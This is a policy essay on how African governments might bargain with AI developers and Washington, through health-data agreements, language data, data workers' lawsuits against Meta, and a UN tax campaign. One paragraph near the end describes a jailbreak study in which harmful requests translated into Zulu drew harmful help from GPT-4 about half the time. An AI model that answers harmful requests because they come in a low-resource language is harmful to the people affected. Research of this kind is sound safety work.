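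The United States doesn't always retaliate. Nigeria's penalties against Meta apparently did not prompt a separate tariff, perhaps because Meta could fight them in court. A rule that applies equally to American and Chinese developers would also be easier to defend than a tax designed for a few American firms. If several countries acted together, developers would take African rules seriously, but Washington would also be more likely to notice.

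### Copying European rules

African governments could ask for what the EU already requires. A developer that has documented and tested its model for the EU could send much of the same material to Kenya or Ghana. In the earlier example, the developer earned $4.8m a year in profit from Nigeria, so a new rule costing $10m would drive it out. If reusing its EU material cut the extra cost to $1m, the developer would have a reason to stay.

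Bradford writes that EU regulation gives developing countries an opportunity to "outsource their regulatory pursuits" to a more experienced regulator. EU laws are detailed and available in languages that African lawyers use, including French and Portuguese. Siegmann and Anderljung expected governments to copy the AI Act most readily where there were no large AI companies to oppose it, and no African country has such companies. Many African countries have already modelled their data protection laws on European ones.

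The objection is that European rules impose compliance costs and reflect European priorities. Gichana warns that demanding audit and paperwork requirements could exclude African firms from their own markets. A foreign developer has already paid for its compliance work in Europe, but a start-up in Nairobi hasn't. If the start-up spends $200,000 on a high-risk system, the estimates for the EU's draft imply $12,000 to $34,000 in extra costs, which it must spread over few customers. Critics of Kenya's bill have suggested the more flexible approaches of Britain or Singapore for this reason. European lawmakers also had no particular reason to worry about how a model behaves in Yoruba, or about elections in countries where developers employ hardly any staff.

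African governments could avoid much of this by copying EU law selectively. They could leave out most of the high-risk rules and adopt only the duties for the largest general-purpose models, which no African firm currently builds. The law could accept European documents as proof of compliance and add one local requirement, such as safety results in a country's main languages. Developers might still refuse to share confidential reports with a regulator they don't know, and the EU could weaken those rules without consulting anyone in Africa.

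Almost all the companies covered by such a law would also be American or Chinese, which would make it easier for the US government to call it discriminatory. African governments could reply that the EU requires nearly all the same things, and that the extra tests would cost very little. They would be in a stronger position if the EU agreed to recognise the African test results in return, since American retaliation would then also affect European interests.

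## Disputes over health data in agreements with the United States

Besides imposing tariffs, Washington can pressure African governments through health aid, which pays for much of the HIV and malaria treatment in some countries. From late 2025 the State Department offered this money under new agreements, in which it also asked for health data and disease samples. Several governments objected and a few refused. Because every negotiation began from the same American template, the disputes make it fairly easy to compare how well different states can bargain with data.

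### The template

The Trump administration dismantled USAID, the main American aid agency, in 2025 and published a new global health strategy that September. Each partner government signs a memorandum covering 2026 to 2030, under which American funding falls while the partner's own health spending rises, according to KFF's *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026). By mid-October 2026, at least 36 countries, 25 of them African, had signed agreements worth more than $27.2bn in total, according to EFE's *Un tribunal de Kenia levanta el bloqueo sobre un acuerdo de salud* (2026).

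Two more agreements usually accompany the memorandum. One opens the partner's health data systems to American officials. The other covers specimens, which include biological samples and genetic sequences from diseases that could cause an epidemic. Zimba (2026) reports in *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal* that at least nine African countries have promised to send data and specimens within five days of a request. The United States can pass them to as many as ten American organisations outside government, which may use them to develop tests and treatments. The country that supplied the material would have to pay for those products, and would receive them only after American needs were met and if funds allowed.

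Under the US template, governments would share specimens and data for 25 years in return for at most five years of funding. Public Citizen's *"America First" Global Health Agreements* compares the template with nine signed memoranda and the few sharing agreements that are public. Governments cut the 25 years to five, seven or ten in all the specimen agreements it could check and in most of the data agreements. Several also removed or softened a promise to recognise American drug approvals. Most memoranda kept a clause that lets the United States end its support if the partner stops sharing. Even governments that needed the money could evidently bargain, though Public Citizen found no consistent reason why some got better terms than others.

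### Kenya

Kenya signed the first of these bilateral health agreements on 4 December 2025. The United States offered up to $1.6bn over five years and Kenya promised $850m, according to Devex's *The US signs first bilateral health deal with Kenya for $1.6 billion*. Kenya's government said it had not signed a specimen-sharing agreement. Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal* reports that Kenya would share outbreak data on request only if its regulators approved and the data came from work that the United States supported.

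These limits didn't satisfy the Consumers Federation of Kenya (COFEK) or Okiya Omtatah, an opposition senator. Both went to court, arguing that the agreement threatened privacy and that the government had not properly consulted the public. COFEK also warned that no Kenyan court or regulator could recall data once it was abroad, according to The Standard's *High Court suspends sections of Ruto-Trump health deal*. One High Court judge barred transfers of sensitive health data, and on 19 December another halted the whole framework, as JURIST's *High Court halts Kenya-US health deal over constitutional concerns* describes. COFEK later settled with the government and tried to drop its case, but a judge refused because constitutional questions affecting the public remained open, according to Capital FM's *Court blocks withdrawal of petition challenging Kenya-US health data deal* (2026).

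The Court of Appeal lifted the 19 December order on 12 May 2026 and published its reasons in October. allAfrica's *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal* reports that the government told the judges the freeze threatened programmes serving about 1.4 million Kenyans, and that the judges agreed some patients could die if treatment stopped. They did not decide whether the framework was constitutional. It is unclear whether the earlier, narrower order on data transfers still applies. The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026) reports that in November the acting head of the US embassy, Carla Benini, described the shared data as anonymous, but her reported remarks did not specify which data Kenya would send or who would receive it.

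Kenya's government wanted the money and appealed against the freeze. A government that wanted better terms could instead have used the court orders as the kind of commitment Schelling described, by telling Washington that its judges would not allow the original terms.

### Zambia

Zambia held out for longer. In May 2026 its foreign minister, Mulambo Haimbe, said talks had stalled over data-sharing terms that violated citizens' privacy and over American demands for preferential treatment in mining. allAfrica's *Zambia Pushes Back Against U.S. Demands Tied to Health and Minerals Deal* reports that he also objected to Washington making the health and minerals agreements depend on each other. The departing American ambassador, Michael Gonzales, had already called the claim that his government would withhold lifesaving aid to get minerals "disgusting and patently false". But Public Citizen found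 that Zambia's draft health agreement made funding conditional on mining rights, which supports Haimbe's account.

*Zambia is close to resolving $1.5B US health data dispute* (Adegoke, 2026) reports that by late September Haimbe was saying Washington had agreed to remove the disputed data provisions. Zambia and the United States signed on 8 October, according to the table in Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements*. Zambia's health minister said the final agreement had no specimen-sharing conditions and no duty to share individual health data.

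It is unclear whether Zambia accepted less funding in exchange for these changes. Africanews' *Zambia says US health funding talks stalled over minerals, data terms* (2026) puts the original American proposal at $2bn over five years, and the final American share is $1.5bn. But Africanews also reports a leaked offer that fell from $320m in 2026 to $112m in 2030, which would total only about $1.1bn if the decline were even. The $2bn may have included Zambia's own contribution, or Washington may have changed its offer. Either way, the final American share averages $300m a year, compared with more than $400m in 2024.

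Zambia is Africa's second-largest copper producer and still had a minerals deal to settle with Washington (Motsoeneng 2026, *Zambia agrees health deal with US after resolving dispute*), which is probably part of the reason it did well. If so, this is a case of linkage, in which minerals helped Zambia win a concession on data. However, the United States, not Zambia, linked the two subjects, and Zambia may still have to give something up in the minerals talks.

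### Ghana

Ghana rejected the American terms in April 2026. Pressure had grown as Washington's 24 April deadline approached, according to a Reuters report carried by Pulse Ghana, *Ghana rejects health deal with US over concerns about sharing sensitive data*.

Arnold Kavaarpuo, who heads Ghana's Data Protection Commission and took part in the talks, told reporters that the proposed deal would have let up to ten American entities use Ghanaian data without seeking approval each time and identify individuals when they considered it necessary. Associated Press' *Ghana becomes the latest African country to reject a US health deal* (2026) reports that the request also covered dashboards, data models and reporting tools. President John Mahama later said his government also objected to the required domestic spending and to limits on Ghana's own inspections of medicines.

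Talks continued after the refusal. On 10 October Mahama said that the Americans had come back and were willing to change or remove the terms Ghana disliked, according to *US engaging Ghana to review rejected health compact agreement* (2026). *Gov’t reviews revised US health financing proposal after initial rejection* (2026) reports that ten days later the health minister was examining a revised proposal.

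Ghana's digital minister, Sam George, questioned whether any contract with a foreign technology company, however it is worded, could keep Ghana's records out of reach of foreign law. He called such promises of sovereignty "a mirage", according to *Let’s think about how we sign these agreements* (2026). His doubt is reasonable, because a 2018 US law lets American authorities demand data from American cloud companies even when the data is stored abroad.

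### Whether Nigeria refused

Nigeria signed, although iAfrica lists it with Ghana and Zambia as a country that recently rejected a health data agreement. Premium Times' *Inside Nigeria-U.S. Health Deal*, which is based on a review of the signed documents, reports that the American ambassador and Nigeria's health minister signed both the memorandum and a specimen agreement in Abuja on 19 December 2025. The specimen agreement took effect on 18 January 2026 and has the usual five-day deadline. If Nigeria ends it, the United States can keep using whatever it has already received.

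The confusion may come from a separate data-sharing annex. Its published version contains only the words "See attachment" and a notice that the contents are not for public release, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le Nigeria accepte un accord sanitaire américain* (2026). Nigeria may have negotiated changes to the annex that nobody outside the two governments has seen. But Nigeria accepted about $2.08bn in American aid and a duty to send specimens, so its case can't count as a refusal.

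### The price of refusing

The amounts at stake varied enormously. The table divides the American money by five years and by approximate population.

| Country | American money over five years | Per person, per year | Terms on data and specimens | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | $1.6bn | $6 | Data on request if regulators approve, no specimen agreement | In force, court cases pending |
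| Zambia | $1.5bn | $14 | No individual health data and no specimen duty | Signed in October |
| Ghana | $109m | $0.60 | Refused the original terms | Considering a revised offer |
| Nigeria | $2.08bn | $1.80 | Specimens within five days, data terms secret | In force |

Ghana had the least to lose, because the offer averaged $22m a year, less than a quarter of the $96m in American health aid it received in 2024. Most of that aid would be lost whether or not Ghana signed. Zambia took a greater risk. In September the United States announced that it had ended all health assistance to neighbouring Zimbabwe, which had rejected a deal in February, partly over data and specimens. The same month, it announced that it would phase out its funding for Namibia's HIV programme. Local media reported that Namibia had also rejected some of the data terms, though neither government publicly connected the two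 events.

These cases show that a state can withhold its hospital records, since nobody else has copies. The United States can credibly threaten to end health aid because doing so saves it money. Refusing to share health data is harder to justify than a quota on cobalt, because the patients who lose treatment have no part in the negotiation.

Specimens are easier to replace than records because diseases cross borders. If an outbreak in Zambia spread to neighbouring Mozambique, Malawi or the Democratic Republic of Congo, American researchers could get samples there, because all three have signed specimen agreements. AU members have started to work on a joint position. Pan-African News Wire's *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework* (2026) reports that on 22 October 2026 they validated a continental framework for health data, under which countries could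 share information while keeping control of their own systems. The AU expects to consider the final text in 2027, by which time its members' separate deals will have been running for a year or more.

Withholding samples has changed international rules before. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO) because it feared that companies would use them to make vaccines Indonesians couldn't afford. In 2011 WHO members agreed on a framework under which manufacturers that use flu samples commit some of their vaccines or other products to countries in need. Indonesia had leverage because the virus was spreading there, vaccine makers needed recent samples, and a pandemic would have threatened rich countries too. WHO members have been trying to extend this kind of exchange to other diseases. Health Policy Watch's *US Africa bilateral deals steam ahead*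 warns that bilateral agreements could undercut the talks by giving the United States early access without a global deal.

### Which data AI developers need

African governments hold hardly any data that is as valuable to AI developers as those flu samples were to vaccine makers. No frontier developer was a party to the health agreements, and the American organisations that receive specimens are supposed to use them for medicine. Four kinds of data might interest a developer.

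| Data | Developers' need for it | What a state can withhold | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-held health records | High for some medical products, low for general models | Nearly all, until it gives someone a copy | Records from other countries |
| Text already on the web | High, but developers already have it | Very little | None needed |
| New speech and text in African languages | High for good service in those languages | Its own archives, but not what private speakers record | Paid recordings, synthetic data |
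| Conversations with users | Useful for improving models | Some, through data-protection law | Other users, paid testers |

African health records could help a company develop a product that diagnoses malaria or sickle-cell disease, which are common in much of Africa and rare in the United States. They are less useful for a general-purpose model, which can learn most of its medicine from textbooks and published research. Synthetic patient records can help a developer test software, but they are a poor substitute for real records in showing how a disease appears in people, because they only reproduce patterns that someone has already found. A health ministry could therefore bargain with a company that makes diagnostic tools, and it would do better to let the company analyse records inside the country than to hand over a copy.

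Public text gives a government almost no leverage. South Africa publishes a newspaper, *Vuk'uzenzele*, in all the country's official written languages, and researchers have turned it into datasets that anyone can download. The government could stop publishing it, but that would harm readers and wouldn't remove existing copies. Authors and publishers have somewhat more power. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, after an American judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. African publishers could bring similar claims over pirated copies, but that would give leverage to them rather than to their governments.

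User conversations show how people phrase requests, including when they mix Swahili with English or use slang for a drug or a weapon. A regulator could forbid developers to train on these conversations. A developer could comply by excluding that country's accounts, and it would lose little because Africans make up a small share of use.

Companies may find it easier to get data from governments that want something in return. Okolo (2026), in *Multilateralism*, warns that AI companies see poorer countries as a source of data for improving their models, and that partnership agreements may give them access that officials don't notice or understand. She also says that the Kenyan health agreement would open sensitive data to the United States for decades. That length of time fits the template better than the shorter terms most governments negotiated. Her advice to study such clauses before signing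 is still good, because a government has the most influence over its data before it gives anyone a copy.

### What African-language data is worth

African languages look like a more promising bargaining asset because developers lack data in them, especially speech. English makes up more than 40% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, while Hausa and Yoruba each account for a tiny fraction of 1%.

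But a developer can pay for new recordings. African Next Voices, a project by African researchers, recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages from Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa with a $2.2m grant from the Gates Foundation, or roughly $240 an hour. At this price a developer could record 500 hours in each of 50 languages for about $6m, or 0.06% of $10bn in revenue. It also wouldn't need permission from every government, because Hausa speakers also live in Niger and Ghana, and Swahili speakers live in half a dozen countries.

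Synthetic data lowers the cost further. *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (DeRenzi et al., 2025) describes a system trained to transcribe Hausa partly from sentences that language models wrote and speech software read aloud. With 250 hours of real speech and 250 hours of synthetic speech, it did as well as a system trained on 500 hours of real speech, and the synthetic recordings cost less than 1% as much as real ones. The method still required real Hausa recordings. Languages without decent speech software would gain less from it, and synthetic sentences can miss the way people really talk.

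The model of threats can help estimate how much leverage remains. Suppose Nigeria's public broadcaster refused to license its Hausa archive to a developer with $10bn in annual revenue, of which $24m comes from Nigeria. If good Hausa speech would increase Nigerian sales by 10%, the developer would lose $200,000 a month without it. If recording a replacement took six months, the developer would lose $1.2m in sales and spend $240,000 on 1,000 hours of new speech. The broadcaster would give up only a licence fee, so its threat would be much more believable than a threat to ban cobalt exports. The developer might well agree to test its model's safety in Hausa, but it wouldn't change how it releases models to avoid losing $1.4m. A refusal would also make Nigerians wait longer for a chatbot that understands them.

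### The Nwulite Obodo licence

African researchers have begun to set their own terms for the use of data. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, written by researchers at the University of Pretoria and Strathmore University in Nairobi, lets users in African and other developing countries use a dataset free of charge if they credit its source. Users in richer countries must also share benefits with the communities that supplied the data, for example by paying royalties. Standard open licences set the same terms for users in all countries.

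The licence can't raise the price of data much above the cost of recording it again, and developers can often find similar material on freer terms. Mozilla's Common Voice project, for instance, offers anyone more than 2,000 hours of Kinyarwanda speech for free. A licence holder would also struggle to prove that a developer had trained a closed model on its recordings.

The licence is about sharing benefits, not AI safety, but a university or broadcaster negotiating with a foreign developer could add a safety condition, such as published safety tests in the language concerned. The data would help the developer's model pass those tests.

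A secret set of test questions might give African institutions more lasting influence than a training dataset. Once a developer has copied a dataset, it no longer needs the dataset's owner, but a test loses its value if the developer trains on the questions. A university in Kano could keep its Hausa questions secret and give the developer only the scores and a few examples. Developers could write their own tests, but a government deciding which model to buy would find an outside result more convincing.

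## Kenya's data workers and the bargaining power of African talent

AI developers can't make full use of recordings, pictures and text until people have sorted and labelled them, and many of these workers live in Nairobi. Since 2022, almost 200 people who did similar work for Facebook have sued its owner, Meta, in Kenyan courts. Their cases test whether a country gains power over a technology company by hosting workers the company relies on. African AI researchers are a much smaller and better-paid group, and many of them emigrate.

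### What data workers do

Some data workers label raw data, for example by drawing an outline around every pedestrian in a street photograph. Others compare a chatbot's answers or sort harmful text so that a model can learn to recognise it.

A rater might see a parent's question in Swahili about how much paracetamol to give a feverish baby, along with two answers. One answer confidently gives a dose. The other asks how much the baby weighs and explains when to see a doctor, so the rater chooses it. From many thousands of such choices, software learns to give every answer a score $r$. It usually assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

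$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores two points more than answer B, about 88% of raters should choose A. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Raters in Nairobi can therefore influence how a chatbot talks to people everywhere, although they follow the developer's instructions.

The best-documented example of filtering work is the labeling that employees of the outsourcing company Sama did for OpenAI. Billy Perrigo reported in Time in January 2023 that they read descriptions of sexual abuse and violence, and that OpenAI used their labels to build a filter for ChatGPT. Workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama said the rate also covered its other costs. The company defends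 its record in the Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026), saying it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support.

### The cases against Meta and Sama

The people suing Meta were content moderators, who removed violent and abusive posts from Facebook. Sama employed them in Nairobi, where it also labelled data for AI, so much the same question of who is responsible for outsourced workers applies to data labellers.

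Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, brought the first case. He alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and retaliation for trying to form a union. Lawyers for Facebook and Sama asked the court to stop him from speaking to the press, according to Nothias (2026). In January 2023 Meta closed the moderation centre that Sama ran for it and moved the work to another contractor, Majorel. Many of the dismissed moderators then sued too. They allege that Meta told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In May 2023, more than 150 moderators for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner ByteDance formed a union.

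| Petitioners | Filed | Main claims | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Motaung | May 2022 | Trafficking, poor conditions, union-busting | In the labour court, no decision on liability |
| About 185 moderators | March 2023 | Unfair dismissal, blacklisting, psychological harm | Joined with Motaung's case |
| Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group | December 2022 | Facebook's algorithms spread incitement during the Tigray war | In the High Court, which is considering new evidence |

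Meta argued that it was a foreign company with no business in Kenya and that it had never employed the moderators. In *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), Kenya's Court of Appeal dismissed both of Meta's appeals and held that these were questions of fact for a full trial. Some accounts suggest that the court decided more than this. Nothias writes that a lower court found Meta to be the moderators' "true employer", but the appeal judges left that point open, so the moderators still have to prove it.

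The moderators lost their largest early gain on appeal. In June 2023 Justice Byram Ongaya ordered Sama to keep paying them and Meta to provide medical and psychological care. The Court of Appeal later set his orders aside because they amounted to a final judgment at a preliminary stage, according to The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*.

The two sides tried to settle in August 2023, when Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice, agreed to mediate. They had 21 days, but the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, said the companies kept asking for more time and then refusing to accept responsibility. The talks had collapsed by October, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*.

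The labour court ordered a Meta executive, Laura O'Hanlon, to appear for cross-examination, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The order was only a procedural win for the moderators, though the report's headline presented it as the court backing them. The case was in court again on 19 October, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026). More than four years after Motaung filed his petition, no Kenyan court had decided whether Meta was liable.

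It is hard to say how much Meta could lose. The Associated Press reports that the moderators want $1.6bn, which would be more than $8m each. Nothias gives the same figure for a restitution fund that the petitioners in the Ethiopian case want, which seems more plausible. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that another 30 former moderators have sued for 3.6bn shillings, or about $930,000 each. By comparison, Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52m to more than 10,000 American moderators, roughly $5,000 each. It also promised them more counselling and software that muted videos by default, so moderators can win better working practices as well as money, at least in American courts.

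The Ethiopian case shows how moving work can weaken a court's authority. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, explains that the High Court accepted the case because Facebook had a review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed it. Sama stopped that work three months later. Anyone suing Meta today would need another connection to Kenya, such as Facebook's users and advertising revenue there. The moderators' lawyers have made that argument, but no trial has tested it.

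### Kenya's outsourcing bill

Kenya's government could have strengthened the workers' position, but Gathimba argues that it has effectively taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs. On 11 November 2024, less than two months after the Court of Appeal's ruling, the government printer published a bill to change several business laws. Under the bill, according to the text quoted by Outsource Accelerator, an outsourcing company "shall be responsible for any claim raised by an employee" and would not be able to defend itself by saying that somebody else benefited from the work.

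A month later President Ruto said publicly that Sama had come to him about the lawsuits. He claimed that "we have changed the law" and promised that nobody would take the company to court again, according to Business Day's *Inside Kenya’s hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026). But the bill was still before parliament, and the published clause would make Sama easier to sue. Meta would probably benefit most, because it could argue that parliament had made the contractor responsible. The clause doesn't mention the client, though, so a judge might still hold both companies liable. The clause might also not apply to jobs that ended in 2023, since courts are usually reluctant to apply new employment rules to past events.

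Supporters present the bill as a way to bring remote workers under employment law. Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, said the existing law assumed that employees had an appointment letter and a physical workplace, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*. Union leaders replied that three clauses in the bill would shield multinationals. The Standard's *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* reports that in June 2026 the High Court dismissed a challenge by 36 digital workers as premature because the bill wasn't yet law.

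The National Assembly passed the bill on 19 August 2026, but Ruto had still not signed it in late September. It wasn't among the six bills covered by KBC's *Ruto assents to six Bills on Public Finance, Pensions and Social Protection*. A separate proposal would set duty-of-care standards for AI companies as well as outsourcing firms, according to Radio Generation. That would help workers more than the bill would, because Meta or OpenAI could no longer leave workers' safety entirely to a contractor.

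### Moving the work

In April 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and the Guardian reported that Majorel employed about 150 people in Accra to moderate posts for Meta, paying them around 1,300 cedis (£64) a month before bonuses. Some described depression and other psychological harm, though Majorel's parent company, Teleperformance, disputed the criticism. Lawyers were preparing claims in Ghana against Meta and Majorel. If Ghanaian courts accept such claims, companies will be less able to avoid lawsuits by moving work from one African country to another.

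Online work can disappear even faster. Remotasks, a platform owned by the American data company Scale AI, paid Kenyans for small labelling tasks they could do at home. In March 2024 it closed to workers in Kenya with little notice. Scale never fully explained the decision publicly, so it is unclear whether the reason was legal risk, quality or cost.

Sama had stopped moderating Facebook content by then but continued to label AI data for Meta. In April 2026 Meta ended a major contract, and Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi. Sama had tried to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The lawsuits may have contributed to Meta's decision, but the first was filed almost four years earlier, so the timing is weak evidence that they did.

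Such workers have little bargaining power. If the 1,108 employees earned $2 an hour for 180 hours a month, their pay came to about $400,000 a month, or $4.8m a year, which is about 0.003% of Meta's 2024 revenue. Meta could easily have doubled their pay, but it could just as easily hire people elsewhere. A strike would immediately cost the workers $400,000 a month, while Meta would keep every label they had already made and could train replacements in weeks. The labelling contract might also never come back, whereas cobalt buyers generally return when Congo lifts an export ban.

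The government also cannot withhold this labour the way it can withhold an export licence. It could refuse to license outsourcing companies, but that would put its own citizens out of work. A liability rule is more useful because the work can continue while the company pays for the harm. Other African countries would have to adopt similar rules to stop companies from moving to a neighbouring country, and even then India and the Philippines would compete for the contracts.

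The moderators aren't asking for a say in frontier AI rules. If they won everything they wanted, Meta would treat its contractors' staff better, but no developer would have to test or release a model differently. A union of raters could ask for more, such as the right to report dangerous answers to a safety institute without losing their jobs. Developers would give up little by granting that, and it would give African workers a small part in safety testing.

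### Automated raters and expert labellers

Developers can also replace raters with software. In an early method that Anthropic described in 2022, a model used written principles to judge which of two answers was less harmful. Since 2025 developers have also made heavy use of training tasks that a program can check without human raters, such as maths problems with known answers and code that must pass a test.

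Low wages don't protect people from this competition. At the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama, a comparison that takes three minutes costs about 63 cents. A model might read 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) for the same comparison. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, this would cost a fifth of a cent, or about 1/300 as much. Even if a developer paid only the worker's wage of $2 an hour, the human comparison would cost 10 cents, 50 times as much as the model's.

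Demand for people has meanwhile shifted towards specialists. In September 2025 xAI dismissed about 500 general data annotators and said it would increase its number of specialist tutors tenfold. That autumn Mercor, an American company that recruits doctors, lawyers and programmers to train models, said it paid them more than $85 an hour on average. A doctor in Lagos could do some of this work and would be harder to replace than someone labelling photographs. But she would bargain for herself, and Nigeria's government would have no part in the contract.

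Developers have probably become less dependent on African workers for general rating in English. The evidence is indirect, because developers rarely publish how many raters they use in each country. Sama's redundancies show that Meta still relied on more than a thousand people in Nairobi in early 2026, but it is unclear from the loss of the contract whether software or workers elsewhere took over the work, or whether it ended. Automated raters are less reliable in languages that models handle poorly, so speakers of those languages may keep some bargaining power, though a developer can often find them in several countries.

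### Researchers who are free to leave

A widely repeated estimate puts Africa's share of the world's AI talent at about 3%, but such estimates are rough because they differ on who qualifies and whether to include Africans working abroad. Zindi, a data-science competition platform based in Cape Town, worked with the UN Development Programme on a 2024 estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI practitioners had the computing power they needed. This shortage gives ambitious researchers a reason to leave.

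There is less good data on how many actually leave. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation has cited an estimate that about 70,000 skilled people emigrate from Africa each year, but this covers all professions. People can also work for foreign companies without emigrating. Google estimated that Africa had 716,000 professional software developers in 2021, and that 38% worked for at least one company outside the continent. Firms can move too. InstaDeep, an AI company founded in Tunis, moved its headquarters to London, and the German drugmaker BioNTech bought it in 2023 for £362m plus possible later payments.

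A government has no acceptable way to use these people as leverage. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. In 1972, the Soviet Union tried to keep educated people from leaving by charging them for their degrees. The US Congress responded with a law limiting trade with countries that obstructed emigration, and the Soviet Union lost trade as a result.

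Governments can attach softer conditions, such as asking graduates with public scholarships to work in their own country for a few years or repay the money. This may keep some researchers, but it would have little effect on frontier developers because they recruit worldwide. African governments have more to gain by paying for researchers' salaries and computing and using their knowledge.

### Expertise as negotiating capacity

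Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, make a stronger claim for African talent that doesn't depend on withholding workers. They argue that governments learn about some AI risks only in the international forums where specialists discuss them, because nobody volunteers the information elsewhere. A country without its own experts can't get much from those discussions or contribute to them.

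Each country could take a year or two to build this expertise on its own. Wiaterek and colleagues therefore want the new Africa AI Council to gather existing specialists into a working group immediately, and later to create a permanent task force for testing and research. The working group could also represent the region abroad. Wiaterek and colleagues name several places to start, including the ILINA Program and the MIND Institute at the University of the Witwatersrand.

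Kenya was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, so descriptions of Africa as excluded from the network are exaggerated. But membership is of little use without people to prepare for the meetings. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) found concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8% of the African states they had data for, and no dedicated safety institute on the continent.

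Expertise helps a negotiator see which demands the other side could easily accept, though unlike a threat, it doesn't change what the other side can get without a deal. If Kenya's delegate knows that a Swahili safety test would take two people a week, she can ask for it precisely and recognise when a developer exaggerates the work involved. Her government could also offer results that developers want, which would give them a reason to keep negotiating.

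African experts aren't the only people who can produce such results. In 2023 researchers at Brown University in the United States translated harmful requests into Zulu and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It gave harmful help about 53% of the time, compared with less than 1% in English. The researchers used Google Translate, so they needed no Zulu speakers. Native speakers could still find problems that translation software misses, such as coded insults or slang for weapons, and would know which ones matter locally.

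An older negotiation partly supports Wiaterek and colleagues' view. In the late 1990s, governments were drafting the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on trade in genetically modified organisms. African countries had almost no biotechnology industry, and the United States and five other exporters of farm goods resisted strict rules. Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher, an Ethiopian botanist, spoke for the African states and then for most developing countries. Governments adopted the treaty in January 2000. It requires exporters to get a country's consent before first shipping modified seeds there for planting, and it lets countries refuse imports when the science is uncertain.

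Tewolde's knowledge helped those countries agree on detailed demands and defend them. But they could also withhold access to their markets, where exporters wanted to sell seed and grain. The United States never joined the treaty. Its companies have to follow the rules when they export to a country that applies them, but the treaty doesn't control what they develop at home.

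## How the African Group won negotiations on a UN tax convention

The 54 African states at the United Nations negotiate together as the African Group. In 2022, two decades after the Cartagena Protocol, they set out to move the writing of international tax rules to the UN, which was a more ambitious goal than the protocol had been. Until then the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had led the writing of these rules. Most rich governments opposed the change, but by the end of 2024 the group had secured formal negotiations on a treaty. Tax resembles frontier AI in that many of the largest firms are American and African governments had little part in writing the rules. The campaign is therefore a good test of what an African bloc can achieve when richer states object.

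### The grievance

When a company sells abroad, two countries can claim tax on its profit. The source principle favours the country where the business takes place, and the residence principle favours the country where the company is based. Lyla Latif, who teaches law at the University of Nairobi, describes the history in taz's *Juristin über UN-Steuerverhandlungen*. When the League of Nations discussed taxing rights in the 1920s, almost all the countries taking part besides the United States were European, because most others were under colonial rule. They gave priority to the residence principle. The OECD, which has no African member, kept that emphasis in the model treaty it developed in the 1960s.

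Under the OECD model, a country can generally tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, such as an office or a factory. Suppose a Kenyan business pays $100,000 to a foreign software company that has no Kenyan office and makes $30,000 profit on the sale. If a treaty based on the OECD model applies, Kenya collects nothing. If Kenya could instead tax the payment itself at 5%, it would collect $5,000. The company would object that this takes a sixth of its profit, and that it would owe the same $5,000 even if it had made a loss.

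The OECD opened its talks to non-member countries, and in October 2021, 136 governments agreed on a plan to move some taxing rights over about 100 very large, profitable companies to the countries where their customers are. Kenya and Nigeria refused to join, partly because the plan covered so few companies and would have required them to give up their own digital taxes. The plan never took effect because the United States, where roughly half of those companies are based, did not ratify it.

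### How the African Group won the votes

At a UN conference in Addis Ababa in 2015, developing countries asked for an intergovernmental tax body. The conference made decisions by consensus, so rich countries could block the request. The African Group later took its case to the General Assembly, where each state has one vote and no state has a veto.

The process began with a modest request in the UN General Assembly resolution *Promotion of inclusive and effective international tax cooperation at the United Nations* (2022), which passed without a vote on 30 December. The resolution started discussions among governments and led to a report in which the Secretary-General set out three options. The African Group chose a framework convention, a treaty that establishes principles and institutions and leaves the details to separate protocols.

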